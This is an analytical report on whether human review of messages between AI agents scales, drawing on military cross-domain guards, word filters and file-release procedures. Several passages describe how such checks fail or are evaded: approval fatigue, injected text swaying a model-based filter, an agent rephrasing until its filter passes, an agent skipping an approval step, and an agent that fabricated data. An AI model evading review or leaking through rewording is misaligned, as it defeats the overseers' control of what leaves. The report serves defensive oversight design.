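# Human release review of messages between AI agents: does it scale or become a rubber stamp?

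## What human release review is and how to tell it from a rubber stamp

In release review, a person decides whether to let a message cross a boundary or block it before it is delivered. Military and intelligence networks have long used this kind of review to control what leaves a classified system, and some organisations now apply it to messages between AI agents.

A hospital's AI purchasing agent might negotiate with the sales agent of a company that makes infusion pumps. The hospital's agent drafts a message asking for forty pumps by mid-March. The software holds the draft in a queue until a member of the purchasing staff reads it and either releases or blocks it. Most drafts are harmless, but the reviewer is there to catch the occasional one that reveals something the hospital meant to keep private, such as the most it would pay. The supplier may have its own queue for replies.

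The hospital is invented, but the software for such a queue exists. OCIP is a protocol for messages between people's AI assistants. According to its documentation, *agent to agent*, a sender can mark a message "human-only", which obliges the receiving assistant to queue it for its user. A receiver can also require human approval for every external exchange, even when the sender doesn't ask for it. AgentMail's *human in the loop*, the documentation of an email service for agents, describes two arrangements that are easy to confuse. In one, the agent writes a draft and a person approves it before it goes out, which is release review. In the other, the agent copies a manager on every email, so the manager can read all the traffic, but only after it has also gone to the customer.

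### From classified networks to agents

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes agents built on language models as repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. An inter-agent message is content that one agent sends to another, such as a request, a result, a file or an instruction. Agents can also affect each other without sending anything. Reid and colleagues recount a case from 2025 in which four agents spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had fabricated. Another agent had saved an empty file under the list's name in a shared folder. The file misled every agent that came across it, and holding messages for review would not have stopped it.

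The relevant boundary is between two security domains. A security domain is a network or system whose data and users fall under one security policy. When two domains are connected, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the other the low side. A hospital and a pump supplier don't fit this scheme neatly, because neither ranks above the other. For such cases, the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has a convention that whoever owns the connecting system treats its own domain as the high side and all others as low. If the hospital and the supplier both run gates, each is the low side at the other's gate.

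On classified networks, the device at the boundary is called a guard. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *guard (system)* as a computer system that acts as a gateway between two systems with different security policies and that both trust to mediate transfers. In practice, a guard passes a message only if the message meets set release rules. Guards are one kind of cross-domain system. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a cross-domain system to block everything by default and to release data only if it conforms to the policy, or if a manual process reveals any hidden content to a "knowledgeable reviewer" who approves the release.

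Much of this carries over to agents. The hospital has a boundary, a policy on what may cross it, and a person who is responsible for each release. That person still has to know the material well enough to judge its sensitivity, whether a human or an agent wrote the draft. Technical advice for agents has also started to converge with that for guards. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance on a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, reads much like a guard's specification in different vocabulary. It recommends separate trust zones, tools grouped by the classification of the data they handle, scans for disallowed keywords, and a filter on outgoing connections.

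The comparison is weaker on speed. An analyst who sends reports down to a less classified network can write only so many in a day, which happens to limit the reviewer's workload. Agents remove that limit. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, warns that agent processes can outpace human monitoring. The Directorate's older guidance on cross-domain systems notes that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as the data becomes more verbose or more frequent, as it tends to with agents.

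Messages between agents can carry instructions as well as secrets. Guards have always had to handle hostile incoming content, mostly malware, and they do it well by converting the file to another format, which removes the malicious code but keeps the meaning. Conversion does nothing against a sentence whose meaning is the attack. The NSA warns that a downstream agent may treat another agent's output as a prompt to execute when it should be passive content. Such text can look ordinary. In an example from the joint guidance, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to do both, and does. The request contains no secret and no listed word, so a reviewer who checks only for leaks would have no reason to block it. The hospital's reviewer therefore has to keep the price ceiling from leaking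 and also block incoming lines such as "send payment to the new account below".

The reviewer's role also depends on who wrote the message. A report on a classified network has an author with a clearance and a career to lose, so the reviewer is a second check on someone who already has reasons to be careful. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, and that one flaw in a specification recurs in every instance made from it. If the hospital runs fifty copies of its purchasing agent and one tends to mention the price ceiling, the others probably do too. The joint guidance adds that when several agents contribute to a result, it is hard to establish which one caused an error. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person to be answerable for each agent. That would help, because otherwise the reviewer may be the only person who has taken responsibility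 for the message.

It is unclear how much traffic of this kind exists. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, except in coding tools that hand subtasks to helper agents. Consumer products may be moving faster. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes a user who had his assistant ask his sister's assistant for her Netflix code. Most evidence so far on how people review agents comes from approvals of an agent's actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and it applies to messages only by analogy.

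### Detection, false blocks and the rubber stamp

A bad message is one that should have been blocked under the policy in force. Judging a reviewer takes three quantities. The base rate, $b$, is the share of all messages that are bad. The detection rate, $d$, is the share of bad messages shown to a reviewer that the reviewer blocks. The false block rate, $f$, is the share of acceptable messages shown to the reviewer that the reviewer blocks.

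Rubber stamping is approval that no longer depends on a message's content. The detection rate $d$ has fallen to about the false block rate $f$, so the reviewer is hardly more likely to stop a bad message than an acceptable one. A reviewer can perform poorly without rubber stamping. For example, one with a detection rate of 30% and a false block rate of 2% lets most bad messages through, which may be unacceptable, but the decisions still depend on what the messages contain.

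Suppose a person sees all 1,000 messages that the hospital's gate handles, and 10 of them are bad. Two reviewers each block 30 messages, but one reads the messages and the other chooses at random.

| | Reads the messages | Blocks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Messages approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad messages blocked | 9 | 0.3 on average |
| Acceptable messages blocked | 21 | 29.7 on average |
| Detection rate | 90% | 3% |
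| False block rate | 2.1% | 3% |
| Bad messages delivered | 1 | 9.7 on average |

Both reviewers approve 97% of messages, so a manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell them apart. But the random reviewer lets through nearly ten times as many bad messages as the other, and would catch none in about three runs out of four.

The approval rate is $1 - [bd + (1-b)f]$, where $b$ is the base rate of harmful requests, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false block rate. If $b$ is 1%, $bd$ can't exceed one percentage point, so the approval rate depends almost entirely on $f$. A flawless reviewer would approve 99% of this traffic, and someone who clicked "approve" without looking would approve 100%. So if users approve nearly every request from their AI agents, that alone doesn't show whether they are reviewing mostly harmless requests well or not reviewing them at all.

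Other convenient measures fail too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their detection of defects varied a good deal. Checking code is a different job from releasing messages, but the finding is a reason not to use time on screen, clicks or a reviewer's own confidence as a substitute for $d$. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, calls for evaluations to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time and mental load, rather than only checking that there is an approval button.

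Measuring $d$ requires knowing which messages were bad. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known-bad items in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. For real past traffic, they suggest having people judge a set of cases with ample time, then comparing those judgements with what reviewers catch under normal load. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes an easier measure, auditing a sample of approvals. But at a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 approvals would contain about one bad message even if the reviewer had stopped nothing, so planted messages give far more information for the effort. Twenty planted messages would easily separate the two reviewers in the table, since one would catch about 18 and the other, most likely, one or none. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one takes a couple of hundred planted messages in each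 condition.

The test also depends on people agreeing about what counts as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) used three language models as simulated reviewers, each with different instructions about caution, to label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 as safe, and the cautious one marked 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these did, but planted messages should still break the policy clearly, or the test will measure differences of opinion.

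### More review, less review, or different review

A common answer to the risks of agents is that more review is safer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives the reasoning. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before deployment leaves gaps, and checking only the final output misses errors made along the way. People therefore need to supervise the agent while it runs. The joint guidance from the cyber agencies also favors human review but goes less far, recommending human approval for high-stakes actions on top of agreement among several agents.

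The opposite view is that review at high volume is only for show. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each decision the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and says it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which build agents themselves, have named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving without scrutiny. Hylak expects personal agents to produce endless permission requests, which people will then switch off altogether.

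Turan argues that the result depends on what the automatic stage sends to people, whereas both answers focus on the amount of review. He compares a gate that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second gate's reviewer may meet the dangerous request after three hundred routine ones, with little attention left, even though most people would call that gate safer. In his simulation, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 items, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further item, to a minimum of 20%. When the gate referred everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the 64% of actions with the highest risk scores.

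Turan acknowledges a weakness in this result: he assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people. A reviewer who tires that steeply is bound to do better with fewer items. The simulation shows that extra review can make a gate less safe if attention declines in roughly this way, but whether it does, and how fast, is an empirical question. Microsoft, which sells agents itself, has similarly argued in advice to the US government that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

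### The parts of a gate

At the hospital, an automatic filter first checks each draft. On classified networks this often includes a dirty-word filter, which stops or flags messages containing terms on a list. The share of messages the filter sends to a person is the escalation rate. The reviewer judges each message from what the screen shows of it and its background. Messages wait in a queue whose length depends on how fast they arrive and how many people are on duty. The reviewer's detection rate may change as approvals pile up. Delays and refusals give staff a reason to move the exchange to a shared folder or a private email account, so the gate handles only part of the traffic between the two domains. That part is called the gated share. Someone also has to set the rules for what to escalate, and can rewrite them so that people make fewer decisions.

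Losses at these points compound. Suppose 80% of bad messages are routed through the gate, the filter refers 70% of those to a person and blocks none itself, and the reviewer stops 90% of the bad messages they see. The gate then stops 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about half, of all the bad messages the agents send, even though the reviewer's own record looks excellent.

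## How guards and word filters decide which messages a person sees

At most gates, software checks every message first. It can release a message, reject it or refer it to a reviewer. If it releases a bad message, no reviewer has a chance to stop it, so a reviewer's detection rate matters only for the messages the software refers.

### One message through a guard

*Constructing a High Assurance Mail Guard* (Smith, 1994) describes the SNS Mail Guard, which Smith's employer, Secure Computing Corporation, built to let people on a Secret network exchange email with people on an unclassified one. Commercial office equipment of the time couldn't label documents reliably, so everything on a Secret network was treated as Secret, including routine messages about things like parking. The guard had to decide which messages could leave the network as unclassified.

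Suppose a user on the Secret network writes an unclassified note to a contractor outside and attaches a spreadsheet. Mail software on the guard's high side accepts the note and puts it in a queue. A separate program, the reclassifier, picks it up and runs whichever filters the site has switched on for that route. At a strict site these might be:

1. Format and signature. The body must follow the Message Security Protocol, a standard layout for protected mail, and carry a valid digital signature. The filter can also check that the signature belongs to someone with permission to send mail through the guard.
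2. Addresses. The sender and the recipients must all appear in a database of permitted users.
3. Label. The body must contain a line stating its classification, which the author has to type in.
4. Attachments. Each file must be of a permitted type, which keeps out programs that could carry a virus. The site can also demand a tag and checksum showing that special review software on the sender's own workstation has processed the file.

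If the note passes, the reclassifier relabels it and writes it to a queue on the low side, where a second mail program sends it on. Otherwise it doesn't cross.

Smith's list has no word filter and no human reviewer. Its closest thing to a content check is the label, which gives the author's own opinion of the message. Smith deliberately makes release depend on "the witting act of an authorized individual" rather than on the text. The author judges the message, and the guard checks for evidence that the author has done so.

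That arrangement works poorly with agents. The hospital's purchasing agent can type "cleared for supplier" at the top of a draft itself, and if it holds a signing key, it can sign the draft too. The signature would still usefully show which agent sent the message, but no person would have decided to release it.

Much of the engineering went into making sure that messages could not skip the filters. The guard uses an assured pipeline, a chain of programs in which each can take data only from the one before and pass it only to the one after. The operating system enforces this with a table of which programs may read or write which kinds of file. Neither mail program can read messages across the boundary, so a bug in the mail software can't carry a message around the reclassifier. Smith's formal analysis shows that a message changes classification if, and only if, the active filters accept it.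 Smith claims only that the tests always run, "regardless of how strong or weak the tests themselves might be". If a site switched on only the address filter, it could be confident that messages went to approved addresses, but those messages could still leak information.

In *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, Heckman, Schell and Reed argued that most of the 19 transfer devices on the US government's approved list in January 2012 ran on commodity operating systems that a skilled attacker could subvert. They were promoting their own company's design, but the point also applies to agents. If the approval step is a function in the agent's own code, a bug or a cleverly worded instruction might cause the agent to skip it. The step is much harder to skip if it runs in a separate program that holds the only connection to the outside.

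The filters added little delay. Smith gives an average delivery time of 35 seconds with no filtering, 37 with access control and 44 with digital signatures, and estimates 47 with encryption. In a separate test without filters, where 10,000-byte messages went both ways, delivery took 52 seconds on average and 113 at worst. So most of the delay came from ordinary mail handling. A reviewer who spent one minute on a message would have added more delay than any of the filters. Smith doesn't report how often the filters were wrong.

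### What guards automated and what they left to people

One might guess that guards took over messages in fixed formats, while people kept the free text. The record supports this only in part.

The ACCAT Guard of the late 1970s connected two databases or networks at different security levels and relied on human operators. According to slides by John Woodward of MITRE, a US research organisation, in the Department of Defense's *Proceedings of the Seminar on the DoD Computer Security Initiative Program* (1979), users could write database queries in English or in a fixed "canonical" form, and English queries were first translated into the canonical form.

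| Traffic | Low side to high side | High side to low side |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | No person | Security watch officer reviews it |
| Query in canonical form | No person | Security watch officer reviews it |
| Response to a query | No person | Staff remove sensitive content, then the watch officer reviews it |

In every row of this table, the direction of a message determines whether a person reads it. The watch officer had to read even outgoing canonical queries, which were about as rigid as a message can be, presumably because a question can reveal what the high side is interested in. Nobody read incoming mail, although it was free text. The slides describe mail going up as raising no security issue, which was reasonable when the concern was secrets getting out. That would be a poor assumption for agents, which may act on instructions in the messages they receive. Landwehr (1981), in *Best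 Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, describes ACCAT operators as monitoring the low side's requests too, so practice may have been more cautious than the slides suggest, or the design may have changed.

Landwehr's survey also describes the first attempts to do without the operator. The FORSCOM Guard, which the US Army was testing, sat between several terminals and one host computer, and a single operator screened the traffic for all of them. To make the filtering more accurate, its programs contained information about what users were likely to be doing on the host. Two planned guards, one for NASA's shuttle planning and one for Korean air intelligence, took this approach further and were meant to need no operator. Automation seemed possible because software could predict what the reply to a command should look like. The guards would track whether the user's last command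 was an editing command, which has a stereotyped reply, or a database query, whose answer might reveal sensitive information.

The same survey includes an early example of rubber stamping. SIGMA, a message system in a US military experiment, made users confirm any action that could let information flow somewhere insecure. Landwehr writes that most users confirmed everything without thinking about the implications. He gives no counts, and these users were confirming their own actions, which are easier to approve without thinking than a stranger's message.

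By around 2000, rule-based sanitisers had taken over some of the outgoing traffic. A sanitiser removes or alters the sensitive parts of a message and sends on the rest. Radiant Mercury, a US Navy system, is probably the best known. *Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a patent application, describes how a system of this general kind works. The software splits a report into small pieces, chooses a set of rules based on who will receive it, and deletes or changes any piece the rules forbid. A second component then verifies the changes before release. One report can go out in two versions, for instance one for US recipients cleared to Secret and another for NATO allies.

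Brown and colleagues consider this safe only when the message format is well defined, the rules for classifying each field are well understood, and it is acceptable to delete any free-text fields. This is the best support for the guess about formats, but it depends on the machine deleting free text. The hospital could do the same by limiting its agents to an order form with fields for item, quantity, date and price, but it would lose the negotiation, which is presumably why it wanted agents that write.

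Even when the format was fixed, people still had plenty to do. *Multilevel Security Assessment for the Distributed Mission Operations Network (DMON)* (Danner and Valle, 2005) describes a guard for air combat simulators, which send each other a constant stream of structured data in near real time. Nobody could review such traffic message by message, so people had to decide in advance on rules that would be applied to every message to block, disguise or replace sensitive values. Writing those rules was the hard part. Security staff wrote the first set, but some rules were easy to state and almost impossible to implement, and others could have given the players inconsistent pictures of the same battle. The group found it also needed simulation engineers, experts on the aircraft and a senior engineer from the guard's maker. At one point it found that the guard needed new features to avoid exposing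 critical information. Some protections were so hard to program that the group instead gave participants instructions or changed the scenario.

ISSE, a US Air Force guard, shows the problem with the guess most clearly. *Cross-domain Transfer*, an article by Gwin and Barrett for CSIAC, a US defence information centre, traces ISSE back to 1988, when it only distributed threat updates. It now handles more than 140 structured and unstructured file types, including images, databases and chat. Each route has its own filters for keywords, file types, malicious code and digital signatures. When a filter catches a file, ISSE moves it from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox, and a site can require one or two reviewers. In a 2014 exercise, ISSE also passed twelve channels of live video between an unclassified network and a coalition partner's network with less than half a second of delay. Video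 has very little fixed format, yet nobody can have been approving it frame by frame in that time. When human review would take longer than users will tolerate, the traffic must either go through without it or be held back.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's Multi-Domain Dissemination System lets people review documents before anyone on a lower network needs them. It had about 200,000 users by 2012 and was growing by 30% a year, according to Route Fifty's *DIA message system slashes clearance-level red tape*. One person assembles a package, the system checks it for malware, and a second person has to review it before release. Doing this in advance doesn't shorten the review, but readers don't have to wait for it. One review can also serve many readers. This approach suits finished reports much better than an agent's reply to a supplier's latest offer, because nobody can approve the reply before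 the offer arrives.

Newer guards still allow human review. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists "Reliable Human Review" among the features of X-ARBITOR, ISSE's successor, which handles both structured messages and complex files such as PDFs. American rules leave the amount of review largely to whoever runs the system. STIG Viewer's *Application Layer Gateway Security Requirements Guide* (2025), which reproduces a current Defense Department requirement, says a cross-domain system must enforce human review for the flows and conditions that the organisation defines. Where a fully automatic decision isn't possible, a person "may" review the data, either in place of the filters or in addition to them. The reviewer must see the data as the original application would show it, and the system must wait for an answer. The reviewer can't use an approval to bypass the remaining filters.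 ATO Pathways' *CCI 000033*, the text of a related control, is slightly firmer, calling for human review when the system "is not capable" of making the decision.

Both wordings assume that a system can detect when it can't assess something reliably. A filter that can't open a file returns an error, so that failure is detectable. But if the filter opens the file and misses what is wrong with it, no one is asked to review it.

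Format matters mainly because it affects whether someone can write an adequate rule in advance. Direction, urgency and the option of deleting whatever the rule can't handle also matter. Most of these factors make messages between agents hard to screen. The messages contain free text that nobody wants to delete, they may be dangerous in both directions, and the agents can reply within seconds.

### Plenty of speed figures, no error rates

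Makers and operators of guards publish throughput figures. Everfox (2025) says its High Speed Guard sustains more than 9 gigabits per second on a commodity server. At the 10,000 bytes per message that Smith used in his tests, that would be over 100,000 messages a second, ignoring the overhead of handling each one. Gwin and Barrett (2016) report that one organisation, after consolidating 18 ISSE systems into three, moved more than a billion files a year, or about 2.7 million a day. If its filters had referred even 2% of them, reviewers would have faced some 55,000 files a day, so people there must have been reading a very small share of the traffic. The article doesn't record the exact share.

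None of these accounts gives the share of bad messages that a guard lets through or the share of acceptable ones that it stops, and there seem to be no public figures for Radiant Mercury either. Some of this may be secrecy, since an attacker would like to know a guard's miss rate. But Landwehr complained in 1981 that nobody had a useful quantitative measure of how secure one system was compared with another. He suggested the rate of unauthorised information flow as one of the few realistic candidates, and that rate still isn't public for guards. Decades of operation therefore show that automatic filters can handle enormous traffic, but give very little idea of how much they miss.

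### How a word filter works, and how it fails

A dirty-word filter is the simplest way of checking content. It works roughly like this:

1. The filter extracts the text from the message and its attachments, ideally including comments, file properties and hidden text.
2. It standardises the text, for example by putting everything in lower case and removing punctuation.
3. It compares the text with its list. Entries can be whole words, fragments, phrases or patterns, such as any dollar sign followed by digits.
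4. If something matches, it blocks the message, cuts out the term or refers the message to a person.

If the hospital wants to hide that it would pay up to $2,400 per pump, its list might include "ceiling", "maximum", "budget", "2,400" and "cap".

The filter raises false alarms immediately, because "cap" appears inside "capacity" and "capillary", and a message about infusion pumps is likely to contain at least one of those words. The hospital can tell the filter to match whole words only, but then it misses "caps" and any misspelling. It also still flags innocent uses, such as "Do you sell a ceiling-mounted bracket?" or "maximum flow rate", which is on every pump's specification sheet. Brown and colleagues describe the military version of this problem, in which a single dirty word, such as a protected code name, holds up a message full of useful and harmless information that someone needed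 immediately.

The filter's misses are worse, because nobody sees them. The message "We could stretch to about twenty-four hundred each" reveals the secret without using any listed term. The hospital could add "twenty-four hundred" and then "two point four thousand" to the list, but ordinary writing would still produce phrases that aren't on it.

Some facts are sensitive only in combination. On Monday the hospital's agent might write that it needs forty pumps. On Thursday it might mention that any order above $96,000 has to wait for the next board meeting. Both statements are routine, but a supplier can divide $96,000 by forty and learn that the hospital can pay up to $2,400 per pump without waiting for the board. A filter that checks one message at a time can't catch this, and a reviewer who sees one message at a time isn't much more likely to.

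In the Cryptosmith essay *Observations on Multi-Level Security*, Smith, who also described the mail guard, points out that a Word document can contain text its owner thought they had deleted. He considers sanitising almost impossible to automate, partly because of this hidden text and partly because it takes some intelligence to tell more sensitive information from less sensitive when nobody has marked it. Heckman and colleagues agree that word searches and sanitising rules often need human review as well, because an algorithm often can't reliably establish that data contains nothing sensitive. The word list is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it gets every code name and price ceiling that the organisation wants to hide.

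There is no public data on how much guards miss, so the closest evidence comes from a different task, searching legal documents. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), Blair and Maron tested a large working system that held about 350,000 pages, in which lawyers looked for documents by the words they contained. They estimated how many relevant documents existed by sampling and by having people judge documents blind. The searches had found less than 20% of them. Blair's *Full Text Retrieval* (1986) reports that the searchers believed they had found more than 75%.

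Salton (1986), a specialist in text retrieval, reported that about three quarters of the documents retrieved over 40 searches in the same experiment were relevant. He considered the system typical of what automatic text search could do at the time. The two figures together suggest that the lawyers were so confident because most of what they saw was relevant and they couldn't see what they hadn't retrieved. Someone reviewing a queue of flagged messages also can't see the messages that weren't flagged.

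A dirty-word filter's detection rate could be higher or lower than this 20%. It might be higher because a gate can use a broad list and accept many more false alarms, while a lawyer will narrow a search to get a manageable number of useful documents. It might be lower because a filter runs a fixed list, whereas the lawyers could look at their results and try other words. The people who wrote the archived documents also weren't trying to avoid the search terms. The result is still relevant to filters because people familiar with the subject chose the words, missed four fifths of what they were looking for, and thought they had most of it.

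### Why nearly all flags are false

Even a filter that misses few bad messages can flag more than a reviewer can handle. Three numbers determine what share of its flags are correct. The base rate $b$ is, as before, the share of all messages that are bad. The filter's sensitivity $s$ is the share of bad messages it flags, equivalent to the reviewer's detection rate. Its false alarm rate $a$ is the share of acceptable messages it flags, equivalent to the reviewer's false block rate.

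Out of $N$ messages, $bN$ are bad, and the filter flags $sbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are acceptable, and it flags $a(1-b)N$ of those. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

$$\frac{sb}{sb + a(1-b)}$$

Suppose a gate handles 100,000 messages a day, 10 of them bad. Its filter catches 90% of bad messages and falsely flags 2% of acceptable ones, so it flags 9 of the 10 bad messages and about 2,000 of the 99,990 acceptable ones. Of the roughly 2,009 flagged messages that reviewers get each day, only 9 are bad, which is 0.45%, or one in 223.

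The filter still removes 98% of the traffic from review and raises the share of bad messages among those left from one in 10,000 to one in 223. This is about a 45-fold improvement, which is the ratio of $s$ to $a$. The share remains low because bad messages were so rare to begin with. If 1% of messages were bad, as in the earlier example of the hospital's reviewer, the same filter's flags would be right 31% of the time.

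To the reviewer, though, the filter looks broken, because almost all of its flags are false alarms. Someone who approved all 2,009 flagged messages without reading them would be right more than 99.5% of the time, but would release all nine bad messages that the filter caught. The filter missed a tenth bad message, so the reviewer would never see it.

False alarms will cluster if agents write the messages, though the sum treats them as random. When fifty copies of one purchasing agent ask about ceiling-mounted brackets, they all trip the filter, day after day. A single exception for "ceiling-mounted" would clear all of these false alarms, but each exception also makes it slightly easier for a bad message to get through. Misses cluster too, so the day's bad messages may all get past the filter.

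### What a language model changes in the sum

A language model can classify a message by its meaning. It should easily distinguish a ceiling-mounted bracket from a price ceiling, and it has a fair chance of catching "twenty-four hundred each", so both of the filter's error rates could fall. Lowering one rate has a very different effect from lowering the other, as the following figures show for the same 100,000 messages, 10 of them bad.

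| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Correct flags | Share correct | Bad messages nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2,009 | 9 | 0.45% | 1 |
| 99% | 2% | 2,010 | 9.9 | 0.49% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 209 | 9 | 4.3% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 47% | 1 |
| 50% | 2% | 2,005 | 5 | 0.25% | 5 |

Higher sensitivity makes the gate safer but barely changes the reviewer's workload, which depends almost entirely on false alarms. Reviewers therefore can't judge how much a filter misses from the number of flags, because the first and last rows would look the same to them.

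For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or nine in 100,000. A good model may achieve that, but proving it would take a lot of testing. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need to run about 33,000 messages known to be acceptable to claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below that level. Sensitivity is even harder to test, because a gate like this one receives only ten bad messages a day and nobody knows about the ones it misses. Planted messages help, as they do when testing people. Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent, but that classifier judges an agent's actions, and no comparable figures seem to exist for messages crossing a boundary.

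The hospital could use both a word list and a model. It could run the word list first and have the model dismiss flags that are obviously wrong. If the model threw out 95% of the false flags and wrongly threw out 5% of the correct ones, the 2,009 flags would shrink to about 109, of which eight or nine would be correct. But another bad message would be released roughly every other day, and the model would never check the one that the word list had missed. Alternatively, both could check every message, and a flag from either would send it to the reviewer. That would catch more bad messages, but the reviewer would also get the false alarms from both.

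There is a good argument for keeping the word list, crude as it is, because it flags any message that contains a listed word, whatever else the message contains. A language model used as a filter may be influenced by text addressed to it. For example, a hostile supplier's agent could add a line claiming that the hospital's compliance team had already cleared the message. A filter that runs on the same model as the agents may also miss the same problems they do, and so pass a harmful phrase that the agent writing the message failed to recognize.

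Feedback is a less obvious risk. ISSE has an optional component that lets authors run their work through the automatic filters, see what gets flagged and adjust it before submission. This saves time when the author is human. The ACCAT Guard also sent back a notice when it rejected mail. An agent that gets the same feedback can try again in seconds and keep trying until something passes, even without bad intent. If its task is to get a reply to the supplier and the filter flags "our ceiling is $2,400", it might naturally try "we'd be comfortable in the mid-twenty-fours" next. As agents learn to avoid the listed words, the filter's false alarm rate improves, but its sensitivity drops unnoticed.

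Facts that are sensitive only in combination are still hard to catch, though less so than before. A model could read Monday's and Thursday's messages together and do the division. To flag the result as a leak, it would also need the information that $2,400 was the secret, so the hospital would have to give the filter its confidential figures and its correspondence with the supplier. The filter would then be one of the hospital's most sensitive systems, while also regularly processing text written by outsiders.

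Finally, the American rule that sends a message to a person when the system can't decide is hard to apply to a language model. A sanitiser stops when it meets an unknown format, but a language model asked whether a message is safe to release will nearly always answer, even without good grounds. Someone therefore has to decide which answers count as undecided, usually by asking the model for a risk score and picking a cut-off. Depending on the choice, this could mean 2,000 flags a day or 20. The hospital will be tempted to pick a cut-off that suits the number of reviewers it employs.

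## What a human transfer reviewer does and what the reviewer can see

A person reviews each message above the hospital's cut-off and decides whether it can safely leave. The difficulty of that decision depends a lot on what the message contains. The most detailed public instructions for such a reviewer come from the US defence industry, and much of the text covers how to find parts of a file that don't appear on the screen.

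### Taking one file off a classified computer

The Defense Security Service (DSS) oversaw classified work at private companies for the US government. DSS's *Trusted Download*, which applies rules dating from February 2006, is a procedure for releasing information from a computer system at a lower classification than the system's own. Contractors needed such a procedure because everything on a Secret system counted as Secret, as it did on the networks that Smith's mail guard served.

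Suppose an engineer wants to send a supplier an unclassified slide presentation stored on a Secret computer. DSS requires a "knowledgeable user" to carry out the transfer. This user must be an expert in the subject and have extensive knowledge of all the relevant security classification guides, which set out what information about a project is classified and at what level. The company's security staff must have trained the user in the risks of the procedure. The steps don't require a second person, so the engineer who made the slides could also review them.

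The reviewer opens the slides in the program that made them and reads the headers, footers, notes pages and master templates. On each slide, the reviewer fully ungroups the drawings, then tabs from one object to the next. If the program outlines an object that isn't visible, the reviewer moves it, brings it forward or changes its colour until it shows, or deletes it. The reviewer then saves the slides as flat pictures. This step comes last because it merges the layers, after which the reviewer could no longer remove a classified label hidden under an unclassified box.

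DSS accepts five formats for electronic release: plain text, web pages and three types of image file. The reviewer converts everything else into one of these; a spreadsheet, for example, becomes plain text. A program's source code can cross after review, but the compiled program can't, so someone on the other side has to compile the code again. Other checks cover places that are easy to overlook.

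| Where content can sit | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Hidden text, tracked changes, comments and footnotes in a Word document | Turns on the display of each and reads it |
| The summary in a file's properties | Opens and reads it |
| An object embedded in a document | Deletes it, or saves it as a separate file and reviews that |
| Deleted text that Word's old "Fast Save" feature left in the file | Saves the document afresh in a permitted format |
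| The later frames of an animated GIF | Opens it in a web browser, because Microsoft's Photo Editor doesn't show every frame |
| The name of the file | Checks that the name isn't classified |

The reviewer also has to consider the files together. DSS calls this aggregation. Two unclassified files can make a disc Confidential or Secret if someone could combine them to learn more than either reveals alone. The hospital has the same problem with the forty pumps and the $96,000 board limit. The check covers only the files on one disc, but a disc can hold a whole project's documents, which gives the reviewer far more to compare than a single message does.

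Finally, the reviewer copies the files to a new disc, write-protects it, confirms that it holds only the intended files, compares each file with its original and labels the disc. The reviewer then records the data released, the people involved and the date. DSS admits that no procedure removes all the risk. It says it has tested this one but gives no figure for how much reviewers miss.

### Data transfer agents and the second person

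The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) took over from DSS in 2019. Its *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) keeps most of the steps almost word for word, under the new name "assured file transfer". They still include the suggestion to view GIFs in Netscape, a browser discontinued twelve years earlier. A checklist this specific helps only with the hiding places it lists, and file formats change faster than the list does.

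The bigger change is that every transfer needs a data transfer agent, who is a person despite the title. The company has to train these agents, appoint them in writing and keep their number to a minimum. DSS's *RMF FAQ* (2018) had already classed them as privileged users, meaning people with more than ordinary access to a system. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* requires statements from the agent, the agent's manager and a security officer. The officer certifies that the agent has demonstrated extensive knowledge of the classification guides. The manager promises to have staff make transfers "only when absolutely necessary".

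In the 2020 manual, DCSA also names a subject matter expert, who knows the project and is responsible for getting the file reviewed and cleaned of all project-related data. The data transfer agent is responsible for understanding the risks of the transfer and following the procedure. One person can presumably fill both roles, but if two people do, the one who copies the file isn't the one best placed to judge what it reveals. A hospital could easily end up with the same split, with IT staff running the approval queue and only the purchasing department able to recognise $2,400 as the secret price.

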